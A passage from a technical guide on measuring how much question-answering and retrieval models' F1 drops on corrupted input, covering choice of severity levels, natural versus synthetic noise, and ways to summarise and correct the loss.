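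where q is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Unusual spelling raises perplexity. Unlike the other measures, it involves no comparison with the clean text, so an evaluator has to calculate it for both versions. It can also miss serious damage. Changing "1858" to "1862" in the Notre Dame passage leaves a perfectly fluent sentence with the wrong date.

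Evaluators should state how they averaged any of these measures. If one question has one wrong word in five and another has one in twenty, the pooled word error rate is 2/25, or 8%, while the mean of the two questions' rates is 12.5%. F1 is averaged over questions, so the mean of the per-question rates matches it better.

### Whether a larger change does more harm

Within one corruption method, larger changes to the text usually lower F1 more. Deleting four words from a German question lowered the F1 of Satheesh and colleagues' models about five to seven times as much as deleting one. The size of a change predicts the loss much less well across different kinds of change.

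Perçin and colleagues tested five changes to queries on four retrievers, which are programs that find documents for a language model to read. GPT-4o rewrote each query to make it more formal, add redundant information or add ambiguity, and a separate program inserted typos. The table shows results on BioASQ, a biomedical question set, for BGE Base, which compares vector representations, and BM25, which matches words. The scores are Recall@5, the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the first five results, not F1.

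| Change to the query | BGE Base | Loss | BM25 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.06 | | 45.22 | |
| Formal tone | 34.82 | 1.24 | 37.89 | 7.33 |
| Redundant information | 33.01 | 3.05 | 25.01 | 20.21 |
| Ambiguity | 30.24 | 5.82 | 33.37 | 11.85 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 30.43 | 5.63 | 35.94 | 9.28 |
| Typos in 25% of words | 27.83 | 8.23 | 29.87 | 15.35 |

Perplexity, calculated with GPT-2 Large, was lower for the rewritten queries than for the originals and higher for the queries with typos. For BGE Base, ambiguity and typos at 10% reduced performance by almost the same amount. Unnatural text therefore can't explain all of the losses, although it may contribute to those from typos.

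Embedding similarity predicted the losses little better. The formal queries and those with 10% typos were the most similar to the originals, but BGE Base lost more than four times as much from the typos as from the formal wording. Redundant information made queries least similar to the originals and caused BM25's largest loss, but BGE Base lost more from ambiguity and from both levels of typos. Both retrievers received the same queries, but the five changes ranked differently by loss for each, so no measure calculated from the text alone could have put them in the right order for both.

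Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) conducted a larger study of changes that people had made for their own reasons. Their paper, *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, is the later version of the Wikipedia-revision study whose human check appears above. They built their test set as follows.

1. They collected the full edit history of every Wikipedia article in the SQuAD development set and compared each revision with the one before.
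2. They kept paragraphs that an editor had modified, provided both versions were longer than 500 characters.
3. They looked for SQuAD passages that matched an earlier version word for word and paired each with its edited version. If a passage had several matches, they chose one at random.
4. They kept only questions whose reference answers had all survived the edit. For unanswerable questions, they applied the same test to the plausible wrong answers that SQuAD 2.0 records.

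They then trained 16 BERT-like encoder models, which mark an answer in the passage, on ordinary SQuAD data and compared their F1 on the original and edited passages. The table gives the relative change in F1 for six of the models, including those with the largest and smallest losses on SQuAD 1.1.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0, all questions | SQuAD 2.0, answerable | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
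| ALBERT-base v1 | -1.00% | -1.07% | -2.02% | -0.22% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge v1 | -0.75% | -1.23% | -3.06% | +0.49% |
| DistilBERT-base | -0.60% | -0.71% | -2.76% | +1.71% |
| DeBERTa-large | -0.52% | -1.05% | -2.20% | 0.00% |
| RoBERTa-large | -0.29% | -1.52% | -2.60% | -0.54% |
| BERT-base, cased | -0.21% | -0.63% | -1.84% | +0.60% |

Every model lost a little F1 overall, at most 1.52%. Wu and colleagues give the largest reduction as 3.06%, but that is ALBERT-xxlarge's loss on answerable questions alone. Ten of the 16 models improved on unanswerable questions while getting worse on answerable ones, so part of the loss may come from models abstaining more often on the edited passages. That would also fit the smaller losses on SQuAD 1.1, where models cannot abstain.

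To find out what made an edit harmful, Wu and colleagues compared 384 failures from SQuAD 2.0 with 384 successes. A failure was a case in which at least one model answered correctly on the original passage and wrongly on the edited one, and a success was a case in which all the models answered correctly on both passages. In the 2025 version of their paper, they counted an answer to an answerable question as correct if it was an exact match, and as wrong if its F1 was 0 or the model abstained. Answers with partial credit, such as those with one word too many, counted as neither.

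The number of bytes changed, roughly the number of characters, had almost no relation to failure. The measure they used, the point-biserial correlation, is suited to comparing a number with a yes-or-no outcome:

r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(k(1 − k))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average numbers of bytes changed in failures and successes, s is the standard deviation over all cases, and k is the share of failures. They found a value close to 0, which means the edits that led to failures were on average about as large as the harmless ones. This result is limited because the selection removed edits that deleted a reference answer, many of which were probably large, and because byte counts do not account for passage length. It applies to a mixture of human edits and does not contradict the finding that deleting more words does more harm.

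Two of their printed examples show how weakly the size of an edit can be related to its effect on a model's answer. In a passage about Jacksonville, a vandal changed "World War II" to "World War V", an edit distance of 2. The question was what the city suffered from after World War I, and the passage does not contain the answer. DistilBERT and SpanBERT-large had correctly abstained on the original, but both answered "rapid urban sprawl" on the edited passage. In a passage about construction, editors moved the last sentence to the front, shortened it and reworded much of the rest. Every encoder model still answered "preventable financial problems" when asked what construction projects can suffer from.

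Wu and colleagues also tested artificial corruptions on SQuAD 1.1 passages. Splitting words in two lowered DistilBERT's F1 by 28.25%, while deleting words lowered it by 2.17%. Splitting a word adds only a space, so it changes far fewer characters than deleting the word, though it changes the tokens a lot. However, a split inside the answer can also make a correctly located answer score 0, and the two figures are comparable only if both methods altered similar numbers of words.

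### Where the change falls

The location of an edit was much more informative than its size. Among the answerable questions, editors had changed the sentence containing the answer in 65.5% of failures and 28.5% of successes, so the odds of such an edit were about 4.8 times higher among failures.

Wu and colleagues chose equal numbers of failures and successes, so these figures do not give the chance that an edit to the answer sentence will cause a failure. They also counted a case as a success only if all 16 models answered correctly, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be on a random sample. A third of the failures occurred with the answer sentence intact, so edits elsewhere matter too, perhaps because they add a competing answer or remove context.

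Lost information explains few of the failures, since people could still answer 86% of those they checked. Of the 29 they got wrong, 26 were unanswerable questions. Wu and colleagues think people might also get these wrong on the original passages, but did not show them the originals to test this. The type of edit also explains little. Copy editing (changes to wording, grammar or punctuation) was involved in more than 40% of failures, but the mix of edit types was similar among the successes.

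The location of a corruption in a question is the word it hits. Sun and colleagues tested BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1 with one typo in each question, and varied which word had the typo. They called a word informative if its gradient was large, meaning that a small change to the word's representation would sharply increase the model's error on the correct answer.

| Word with the typo | Exact match | F1 | Drop in F1 points |
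|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 88.2 | |
| Least informative | 41.8 | 67.6 | 20.6 |
| Random | 35.6 | 60.5 | 27.7 |
| Most informative | 23.6 | 45.9 | 42.3 |

With one word altered each time, a typo in the most informative word lowered F1 by twice as much as a typo in the least informative word. All the drops are far larger than ordinary typing errors would cause, because the typos were not random. The published procedure tries different misspellings of the chosen word and stops when one changes the model's answer, so even in the "random" row, only the choice of word seems to be random. BERT-base lost 31% of its F1 in that row, while the models of Satheesh and colleagues lost at most 6.9% when one random character was deleted from a German question. The languages and models also differ, but the selection of typos is the most likely reason for most of the gap.

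Typos that people notice less often can do more harm to a model. In a sentiment test, Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot any typo. When sentences had up to five typos in uninformative words, people noticed something wrong in 41.3 of 100 sentences, and BERT's accuracy was 87.2%. When the typos were in informative words, people noticed something wrong in only 18.8 of 100, and BERT's accuracy was 53.6%.

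Gradients differ between systems, so comparing systems requires a definition of location that depends only on the text. The program can record whether it altered the sentence containing the answer in a corrupted passage, or a name, a number or the question word in a corrupted question. Reporting F1 separately for these groups, alongside the word error rate, would show whether two corruptions of the same size differ in effect because one altered important words more often.

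## Choosing severity levels

The right severity levels depend on what the evaluator wants to know. To predict how well a system will work in use, the evaluator should corrupt the text about as heavily as its users do. To find where the system fails, the evaluator needs a range from no corruption to the level at which F1 reaches its floor, the score a system still gets when the input no longer carries the information needed to answer. For BERT-large on SQuAD 1.1 the floor is about 12, its F1 after Sugawara and colleagues deleted every question word.

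These purposes can call for different settings. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) put typos into about a quarter of the words in SQuAD questions, and four systems lost an average of 11.1 F1 points. When people retyped the same questions, they got about 7% of the words wrong, and the systems lost only 2.4 points. The higher typo rate is reasonable for a stress test, but its result would badly mislead someone planning a search box about the loss to expect from typos.

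### The five levels of ImageNet-C

The best-known fixed severity levels are those of ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It includes 15 types of corruption at five levels each. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a range from "negligible to pulverizing" because the same corruption can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength. A fixed dataset also stops researchers from picking the corruptions that suit their own system.

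Speech recognition researchers had shared sets of noisy recordings since at least 2000, and several teams had tested image classifiers on noise and blur before Hendrycks and Dietterich did. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave every corruption five severity levels, but they did not explain how they chose the setting for each level.

As a result, level 3 of one corruption may not be as strong as level 3 of another. The table shows how much five of the corruptions raised the error rates of two image classifiers, averaged over the five levels. The ResNet-50 figures come from multiplying out the published ratios.

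| Corruption | Rise in AlexNet's error (points) | Rise in ResNet-50's error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 13 | 8 |
| JPEG compression | 17 | 23 |
| Fog | 38 | 30 |
| Frosted glass | 39 | 49 |
| Impulse noise | 49 | 52 |

Equal level numbers don't mean equal harm, since the figures within each column differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing each classifier's errors by AlexNet's, but that evens out the corruptions only for AlexNet. Fog and frosted glass were almost equally hard for AlexNet but 19 points apart for ResNet-50, and no choice of settings could have made them equally hard for both. A level number therefore only ranks severity within one corruption.

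### How text evaluations adopted levels

An early example for text is WildNLP, which *Models in the Wild* (Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues, 2019) introduced and tested on four tasks, including question answering on SQuAD. Instead of choosing a numbered level, the user sets the percentage of words to alter for most corruptions, and sometimes the percentage of characters within each word. By default, keyboard errors affect 1% of words, deleted characters 50% and swapped characters up to 100%, so comparing the methods at their default settings mostly shows the effect of these different percentages. A few methods have no strength setting. The one for common misspellings, for instance, replaces every word on its list.

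WildNLP's keyboard function also alters at least one word whenever the rate is above zero, so rates of 1% and 5% give the same severity level for the 13-word Lourdes question, but not for a 120-word passage.

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, took their five levels from ImageNet-C. They applied them to 11 character and word corruptions of image captions and similar texts, and added five kinds of sentence rewriting with one level each. To keep each text true to its picture, they measured the embedding similarity between the clean and corrupted versions. If it was too low, they corrupted the text again, up to 100 times, and dropped the text if no version passed. This filter is sensible for captions, but it weakens the top levels because it keeps the versions that happened to be damaged least. Different texts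 may also be dropped at different levels. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues found that character corruptions did more harm than word corruptions, but this could change with other settings.

Later evaluations define severity levels differently. *CHAOS* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about charts, sets the level by the number of characters altered, so the same level corrupts a short question more than a long one. *PP3D* (2025), a browser defence against manipulative web pages, used a language model to write five versions of each text. Level 1 has small character changes, level 2 adds some rewording and level 4 reverses the meaning. The developers checked these levels with edit distance, which can't show that the kind of change differs between levels. Mixing kinds of change may be harmless when training a detector. In question answering, however, a passage with its meaning reversed may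 have a different correct answer, so its F1 doesn't belong on the same degradation curve as F1 on misspelled text.

*TESTNAV* (2026) criticises ImageNet-C and several text benchmarks for testing corruptions one at a time, which misses any interaction between them. This matters most for predicting performance in use, since a hurried typist drops letters, capitals and question marks together. WildNLP can chain corruptions, but the evaluator then has to decide how much of each to include, which can only be determined from real text.

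### Anchoring levels in real errors

Ravichander and colleagues' study is especially useful for anchoring severity levels because they made a synthetic and a natural version of each kind of noise from the same 1,190 SQuAD questions. They left the passages clean.

| Noise | Synthetic version | Natural version |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | A program picks each word with a probability of 25% and replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | Three people retype the questions without seeing what they type |
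| Speech | A program reads the questions aloud and Google's recogniser transcribes them | Three people read them aloud for the same recogniser |
| Translation | A program translates the questions into German and back | Google's translator turns professional German translations into English |

The four systems were BiDAF, BiDAF with context-dependent word vectors (BiDAF-ELMo), BERT, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained version of BERT. The next table lists their F1, along with the character and word error rates (CER and WER) of the questions. The last column is the average drop in F1 over the four systems.

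| Questions | CER | WER | BiDAF | BiDAF-ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 71.96 | 75.38 | 84.66 | 84.42 | |
| Keyboard, synthetic | 4.11% | 23.93% | 57.78 | 63.80 | 73.64 | 76.97 | 11.1 |
| Keyboard, natural | 1.78% | 7.42% | 68.33 | 73.32 | 81.84 | 83.37 | 2.4 |
| Speech, synthetic | 3.96% | 16.61% | 66.39 | 70.30 | 77.02 | 81.38 | 5.3 |
| Speech, natural | 12.96% | 30.67% | 57.64 | 62.49 | 67.13 | 73.61 | 13.9 |
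| Translation, synthetic | 20.51% | 29.36% | 68.01 | 70.05 | 79.08 | 80.93 | 4.6 |
| Translation, natural | 31.89% | 43.34% | 66.90 | 71.06 | 79.98 | 82.13 | 4.1 |

Ravichander and colleagues' synthetic noise was too heavy for keyboard input, where they could set the typo rate freely, and too light for speech, because a computer voice is easier to transcribe than a person. They attribute the difference in F1 loss between synthetic and real typing to the typo rate, and the figures mostly support them. Synthetic typing had a word error rate of 23.93% and lowered F1 by 11.1 points. If loss grows in proportion to word error rate, the loss at real typing's 7.42% would be 3.4 points, not far above the actual 2.4. The same calculation underestimates the loss for real speech. Scaling the 5.3 points lost on synthetic speech, at a word error rate of 16.61%, to real speech's 30.67% gives 9.8 points,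 but the actual loss was 13.9.

Part of the loss on speech input comes from missing punctuation rather than misheard words. Speech recognisers usually leave punctuation out, and removing it from otherwise clean questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points. A simulation that matches a recogniser's word error rate but keeps the punctuation would therefore be too easy.

Word error rate is also a poor guide to severity across different kinds of noise. Synthetic translation and natural speech had nearly the same rate, about 30%, yet F1 fell by three times as many points on speech. Translation often replaces one good wording with another ("chair" became "President"), which still counts as a word error.

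The choice of severity level mattered less for ranking the systems. RoBERTa had the highest F1 on all six noisy sets, followed by BERT, BiDAF-ELMo and BiDAF, so a rough simulation would have been enough to identify the best system, but not to predict its score.

Even the natural keyboard set only approximates real typing. The typists could not correct their mistakes, which raises the error rate, but they had the right spelling in front of them, which lowers it. Ravichander and colleagues also found 124 typographical errors in 150 questions from Yahoo! Answers. They attributed only 31 of these to slips in typing, because the writers may have believed that the other spellings, such as "warrenty", were correct. Of the 31 slips, ten were missing letters and nine were swapped neighbouring letters. Only one came from hitting a neighbouring key, which is the only type of error in the synthetic set.

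For speech, the error rate depends heavily on the recogniser. Google's made errors in 16.6% of words on the computer voice and 30.7% on the human ones, while ESPnet, an open-source recogniser, reached 56.8% and 70.1% on the same recordings. The spoken SQuAD passages of Li and colleagues had an error rate of 22.73%, between Google's two rates. All of these recognisers date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, so an evaluator should transcribe a sample with the recogniser that users will have. For scanned text, an evaluator should likewise measure the character error rate on the collection itself, by typing out a few dozen pages and comparing them with the scanner's output, rather than borrow a figure from other documents.

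Error rates can also come from corrected writing. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier evaluators had set their noise levels arbitrarily. They counted how often writers made each of eight kinds of error, from wrong capitals to reordered words, in essays and web posts that annotators had corrected. Their program inserts errors into clean text at those frequencies. It draws a separate error rate for each sentence, because real mistakes bunch together, and it can scale the average rate up or down.

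| Writers | Words and punctuation marks corrected |
|---|---|
| English, native students | 4.7% |
| English, learners (three collections) | 6.6% to 11.7% |
| Czech, native students | 5.8% |
| Czech, native speakers in web discussions | 15.6% |
| Czech, learners | 22.1% |
| German, learners | 16.8% |

Native Czech speakers needed almost three times as many corrections in web discussions as in school essays, so the setting can affect the number of errors as much as the writer's command of the language. These correction rates give a plausible range for careless and non-native writing, but they include grammar and punctuation as well as typos, and people write questions differently from essays.

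As Náplava and colleagues raised the error rate to 30%, performance at grammatical analysis, name recognition and translation fell roughly linearly, whichever group's errors they imitated. They concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of errors, and they advise testing near the observed rate. Their conclusion seems sound for mixtures of ordinary writing errors, which are all they compared, but the gap between speech and translation noise in *NoiseQA* shows that it doesn't extend to every kind of noise.

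### Setting the levels

The following procedure works for either purpose.

1. Write down the purpose and, if the aim is to predict performance in use, measure the error rate on a sample of real input.
2. Run a pilot on a few hundred questions with a system that is not part of the comparison. On SQuAD, take them from the development set, because the system has already seen the training questions, and leave them out of the final comparison.
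3. Include zero, passing the clean text through the same program. A drop at zero means that the program itself changes something, such as spacing or the position of the answer.
4. Run the pilot at widely spaced rates up to the floor, then place the final levels closer together where F1 changes fastest. Some methods level off early, and further levels beyond that point add little.
5. Keep the positions altered at one level altered at the next. The simplest way is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each word and alter the word at every level whose rate is above that number. The replacement text should stay the same too.
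6. Measure the realised change at each level and confirm that it rises. Count how many questions are identical at neighbouring levels.
7. Fix the levels, the program version and the random seed before running the systems to be compared.

Suppose a pilot system's F1 is 85 on clean text, 80 at a corruption rate of 10%, 70 at 20%, 40 at 40% and 15, the floor, at 80%. Five evenly spaced rates (16%, 32%, 48%, 64% and 80%) would leave a gap of 22 points between the first two levels and 10 between the last two. Linear interpolation between the pilot scores gives equal steps of 14 points at rates of about 19%, 29%, 38%, 58% and 80%. Other systems' scores will fall somewhat differently, so the steps will be equal only for the pilot system.

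Keeping the altered positions from one severity level to the next ensures that any difference in score between the levels comes from the added corruption. If the positions were chosen at random again for each level, "Lourdes" might be misspelled at 10% and intact at 20%, and the system could do better on the more heavily corrupted question.

Fixing the levels in advance matters because the result of a comparison can depend on them. In *NoiseQA*, BERT was 0.2 points ahead of RoBERTa on clean questions, 1.5 behind on naturally mistyped ones and 3.3 behind on the synthetic typos. Someone who chose the level after seeing these results could report either a tie or a clear win for RoBERTa.

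### From a typo rate to three levels

A small test of typing errors can base its severity levels on the natural keyboard set. Level 1 uses that set's word error rate of 7.42%, rounded to 7.5%. Typing errors appeared in 51.6% of the questions, so if those questions were of average length, about 14.4% of their words were wrong (7.42 / 0.516). Level 2 doubles the level 1 rate to 15%, which is close to this estimate for questions with at least one error. Level 3 doubles it again to 30% as a stress test.

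Each chosen word has either one letter removed or one pair of letters swapped, since these are the most common errors in the Yahoo! Answers sample. Suppose four words in the Lourdes question are assigned random numbers below 0.30: "allegedly" (0.05), "appear" (0.12), "whom" (0.21) and "France" (0.28).

| Level | Nominal rate | Question | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France? | 0% |
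| 1 | 7.5% | To whom did the Virgin Mary allegdly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France? | 7.7% |
| 2 | 15% | To whom did the Virgin Mary allegdly apepar in 1858 in Lourdes France? | 15.4% |
| 3 | 30% | To whmo did the Virgin Mary allegdly apepar in 1858 in Lourdes Frnce? | 30.8% |

Most questions will not match the nominal rates exactly. At level 1, independent draws leave a 13-word question untouched 36% of the time (0.925^13), whereas the typists left 48% of all questions untouched. Some of the difference may come from shorter questions, and the rest from errors clustering in the same questions. If the share of untouched questions is still too low over the whole test set, the evaluator can draw a separate rate for each question, as Náplava and colleagues do for sentences.

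The evaluator can also use the natural set to check level 1. BERT lost 2.8 points on the retyped questions. If the same model loses 5 points on the simulated typos at the same word error rate, the simulated typos are harsher than real ones, and the evaluator should change the kind of typo before adjusting the rate.

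## Expressing the loss of F1 and its uncertainty

Testing produces one clean F1 and a corrupted F1 for each severity level. Readers usually want a single number for the loss, and there are several ways to calculate it. The choice of formula can change which of two systems appears more robust, even when both were tested on the same corrupted text. The loss is also an estimate, because other questions or another random corruption would have given a somewhat different figure.

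### The loss at one severity level

Let F₀ be the F1 score on clean input and F_s the score on input corrupted at severity level s, both on a scale from 0 to 100. In an invented example, a corruption lowers system A from 92 to 84 and system B from 80 to 72.5.

| Summary | Formula | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted F1 | F_s | Quality of the answers on corrupted input | 84 | 72.5 |
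| Absolute drop | F₀ − F_s | Points lost to the corruption | 8 | 7.5 |
| Relative drop | (F₀ − F_s) / F₀ | Share of the clean score lost | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Growth of error | (100 − F_s) / (100 − F₀) | Factor by which the error grows | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A loses more points than B, but B loses a larger share of its clean score. A's error doubles while B's grows by 38%, which makes A look much more fragile than B, even though A still gives better answers on the corrupted text.

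Someone choosing a system for corrupted input should go by corrupted F1 and pick A. The absolute drop is more useful for deciding whether to clean up the input first, because a perfect spelling corrector could recover at most that much, 8 points for A and 7.5 for B. The relative drop helps when clean scores differ a lot, as between an easy and a hard dataset. Growth of error matters when someone has to correct wrong answers by hand. With A, corruption would double that person's workload, though it would still be smaller than with B.

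Points lost and growth of error can also rank real systems differently. On the Amazon reviews used by Miller and colleagues, the XLNet variant XLNet-123 fell from 94.9 to 85.7 F1 and a version of BiDAF fell from 77.2 to 56.2. BiDAF lost more than twice as many points (21.0 against 9.2), but its error (100 minus F1) grew by a factor of only 1.9, while XLNet-123's grew by 2.8. The same loss in points produces a larger growth of error when the clean score is near 100, because the clean error in the denominator is small.

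The relative drop has to be calculated from the average F1 scores on clean and corrupted text. Averaging the relative drops of individual questions doesn't work, because a question that the system already gets wrong on clean text has a clean F1 of 0, and the calculation would divide by zero.

### The loss over several levels

The pilot system from the earlier example of choosing levels had an F1 of 85 on clean text, 80 at a corruption rate of 10%, 70 at 20%, 40 at 40% and 15 at 80%. Three summaries each reduce such a curve to one number. Here r_s is the rate at level s, L is the number of corrupted levels, and r̄ and F̄ are the mean rate and mean F1 over all levels, including the clean one.

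| Summary | Formula | Pilot system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative drop | (1/L) Σ (F₀ − F_s) / F₀ | 39.7% |
| Fitted slope | Σ (r_s − r̄)(F_s − F̄) / Σ (r_s − r̄)² | −0.93 points per percentage point |
| Area under the curve, divided by its width | (1/r_L) Σ (r_s − r_{s−1})(F_s + F_{s−1}) / 2 | 47.2 |

The mean relative drop gives every corruption level the same weight, so it depends on which levels the evaluator chose. Adding a level at 60%, where a straight line between the neighbouring points gives an F1 of 27.5, would raise the mean drop from 39.7% to 45.3%, even though the system and the curve have not changed. The area under the curve would stay at 47.2, because it weights each stretch of the curve by its width. This area is the average F1 for a user whose corruption rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80%.

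Few users encounter every corruption rate equally often. If the evaluator knows how often each rate occurs, it is better to weight the scores by those frequencies. For example, if 70% of questions were clean, 20% were corrupted at a rate of 10% and 10% at a rate of 20%, the pilot system's expected F1 would be 82.5.

The slope is the easiest of the three to explain, but it is only accurate if the curve is nearly straight. The pilot system lost 0.5 F1 points per percentage point of corruption up to a rate of 10%, 1.5 between 20% and 40%, and 0.6 after that. At 40%, the fitted line predicts an F1 of 48.8, which is almost 9 points too high. A slope is more reliable over a short range, well before the curve levels off at the floor.

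For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich use two further summaries, which compare a system with a reference system. With 100 − F1 in place of the classification error, they become:

corruption error = Σ (100 − F_s) / Σ (100 − F_s^ref)

relative corruption error = Σ (F₀ − F_s) / Σ (F₀^ref − F_s^ref)

Both sums run over the severity levels of one corruption method, and the evaluator then averages the ratios over all methods. Corruption error compares how many errors the two systems make on corrupted input, and relative corruption error compares how much F1 they lose. If B is the reference, A's corruption error is 16/27.5, or 0.58, because A makes far fewer errors than B. Its relative corruption error is 8/7.5, or 1.07, because it loses slightly more F1.

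Image classifiers followed a similar pattern as they improved. Mean corruption error fell from 100% for AlexNet, the reference, to 76.7% for ResNet-50, while relative corruption error hardly changed. Most of the progress on corrupted photographs therefore came from better recognition overall. On JPEG compression, ResNet-50 made 77% as many errors as AlexNet, but its error rate increased about a third more than AlexNet's between clean and compressed images.

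Any system can serve as the reference, but its scores at every level have to be public so that readers can convert the ratios back into points. The ratios are also unstable for mild corruptions. Shuffling the sentences of SQuAD 1.1 passages lowered the score of Sugawara and colleagues' BERT-large by only 1.2 points. With that model as the reference, a system that lost 2.4 points would get a relative corruption error of 2, which would make it look very fragile.

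### Subtracting the floor

A relative drop of 100% would mean an F1 of zero, which many corruptions cannot produce. A system that has lost the question can still guess a name or a date from the passage and will sometimes be right. One correction therefore measures the loss against the points that the system could actually lose:

floor-corrected loss = (F₀ − F_s) / (F₀ − F_floor)

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, give figures for this calculation. They trained a separate BERT-base model on each of five datasets. In one test they cut the questions to the first half, the first word or nothing, and in another they shuffled the sentences of the passages. The table shows the shuffling results after the correction, with the score without a question as the floor.

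| Dataset | Clean F1 | No question | Sentences shuffled | Relative drop | Floor-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 49.5 | 70.5 | 6.7% | 19.5% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 34.1% | 70.7% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 32.7 | 64.5 | 12.2% | 22.1% |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 20.2 | 32.4 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 13.4 | 48.2 | 19.8% | 25.5% |

The correction makes the most difference for TriviaQA, where F1 fell by 34% in relative terms but the model lost 71% of the points it had gained by having the question. On NewsQA, where guessing gives a low F1, the two figures are fairly close.

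The SQuAD 2.0 row is misleading, however. The model scored 36.4 with the first half of the question and 22.8 with the first word, but 49.5 with no question at all. Sen and Saffari attribute the rise mainly to unanswerable questions, on which a system gets full marks for abstaining. A system that always abstained would score about 50 on this test set, so the model probably abstained almost every time. Using 49.5 as the floor makes no sense, because the model would then have lost 150% of the available points when it saw half the question.

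On SQuAD 2.0, the evaluator should therefore calculate clean F1, corrupted F1 and the floor on the answerable questions only. The versions of the other four datasets that Sen and Saffari used also contain unanswerable questions, so credit for abstaining may have raised their floors too. SQuAD 1.1 has no unanswerable questions. On that dataset, BERT-large had a clean F1 of 91.5, a floor of 12.0 and an F1 of 62.1 with words shuffled within sentences. Its relative drop was therefore 32%, and its floor-corrected loss was 37%.

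To measure how well guessing alone can score, Sen and Saffari wrote a program that looked only at the first word of the question. For "who" it returned the first person named in the passage, for "when" the first date and for "where" the first place. It scored 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0 and 35.9 on Natural Questions. Returning the first person for every question still scored 26.7 and 24.1. Guessing can therefore score higher under a corruption that leaves the question word intact than under one that removes it. On Natural Questions, BERT scored 50.3 when given only the first word of the question and 32.7 when that word was removed too.

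The floor also depends on the system and on which text the evaluator corrupts. If the corruption misspells the answer itself, F1 can fall below the no-question score, even to zero. The evaluator should measure the floor for each system, treating the answer the same way as in the main test, and report it next to the uncorrected drop.

### Comparing a system with its expected score

Systems with higher clean scores usually have higher scores on difficult input too, and another correction takes this into account. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers and found that much of what looked like robustness was simply better accuracy on ordinary photographs. They proposed a measure called effective robustness, which for F1 is:

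effective robustness = F_s − β(F₀)

Here β(F₀) is the corrupted F1 of a typical system whose clean F1 is F₀. The evaluator finds β by fitting a line that predicts corrupted F1 from clean F1 across many ordinary systems. A positive result means the system did better on corrupted input than its clean F1 would suggest.

Taori and colleagues compare two invented models. One falls from 80% to 75% accuracy on a harder test set, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14, even though the second is still slightly more accurate on the harder set.

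Besides the news, Reddit and Amazon sets, Miller and colleagues collected new Wikipedia questions to measure how much F1 changed when the type of text stayed the same. Three of them also answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from the SQuAD development set, after practising on 500 training questions. The next table gives the average F1 drop for the systems and for the people, and the line relating the systems' new F1 to their F1 on the original SQuAD test set. R² is the share of the variation between systems that the line accounts for.

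| New test set | Drop, systems | Drop, people | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

A slope of 1.36 means that a system scoring 10 points higher on SQuAD scores about 13.6 points higher on Amazon reviews, so its drop is about 3.6 points smaller. A small drop on Amazon reviews therefore does not show that a system with a high clean score is unusually robust.

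The human scores suggest that the new texts are not much harder to understand. People lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, nearly as many as on Reddit and Amazon, so most of their loss on Reddit and Amazon may come from differences in the questions and reference answers rather than the type of text. The human scores are less precise than those for systems. Each person's score has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 1.5 points either way, and on the New York Times set two of the three people did better than on SQuAD while the third did 1.9 points worse. The human scores are precise enough to show that a loss of 14 or 17 points is not inevitable, but not to distinguish a human loss of 0.1 points from a loss of 1 point.

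The correction makes unusual systems easy to spot. XLNet and XLNet-123 had almost the same F1 on SQuAD, 95.1 and 94.9, but scored 81.7 and 85.7 on Amazon reviews. A straight line fitted to five other systems (two versions of BERT, two of BiDAF and a system called Jenga) predicts Amazon scores of 84.8 and 84.5, so XLNet scored 3.1 points below expectation and XLNet-123 scored 1.2 above.

XLNet-123's small advantage depends on the scale used to fit the line. Scores cannot exceed 100, so a straight line tends to fit badly near the top. Taori and colleagues convert each score to its logit, ln(F / (100 − F)), before fitting the line. Fitting the same five systems this way gives expected scores of 86.3 and 85.9. XLNet is still well below its expected score, but XLNet-123 is also below its own, by 0.2 points. An effective robustness of about one point is weak evidence unless the scale has been checked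 and the line is fitted to many more than five systems.

It is less certain that clean F1 predicts F1 on corrupted text. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a later study of such trends, includes several changes of test data for which the systems' scores do not follow a line. When Miller and colleagues ran their systems on passages with a distracting sentence, R² was only 0.79 with a randomly chosen sentence and 0.73 with the most damaging one. In *NoiseQA*, BERT and RoBERTa had equal clean scores but different scores with typing errors. The fit is closer for the spoken passages of Li and colleagues, where a line through the five systems has a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.93. R-NET, which lost the fewest points, is also the furthest above that line, by 1.5 points. An evaluator should plot the systems' clean and corrupted F1 for each corruption method and drop the correction where the scores do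 not follow a line.

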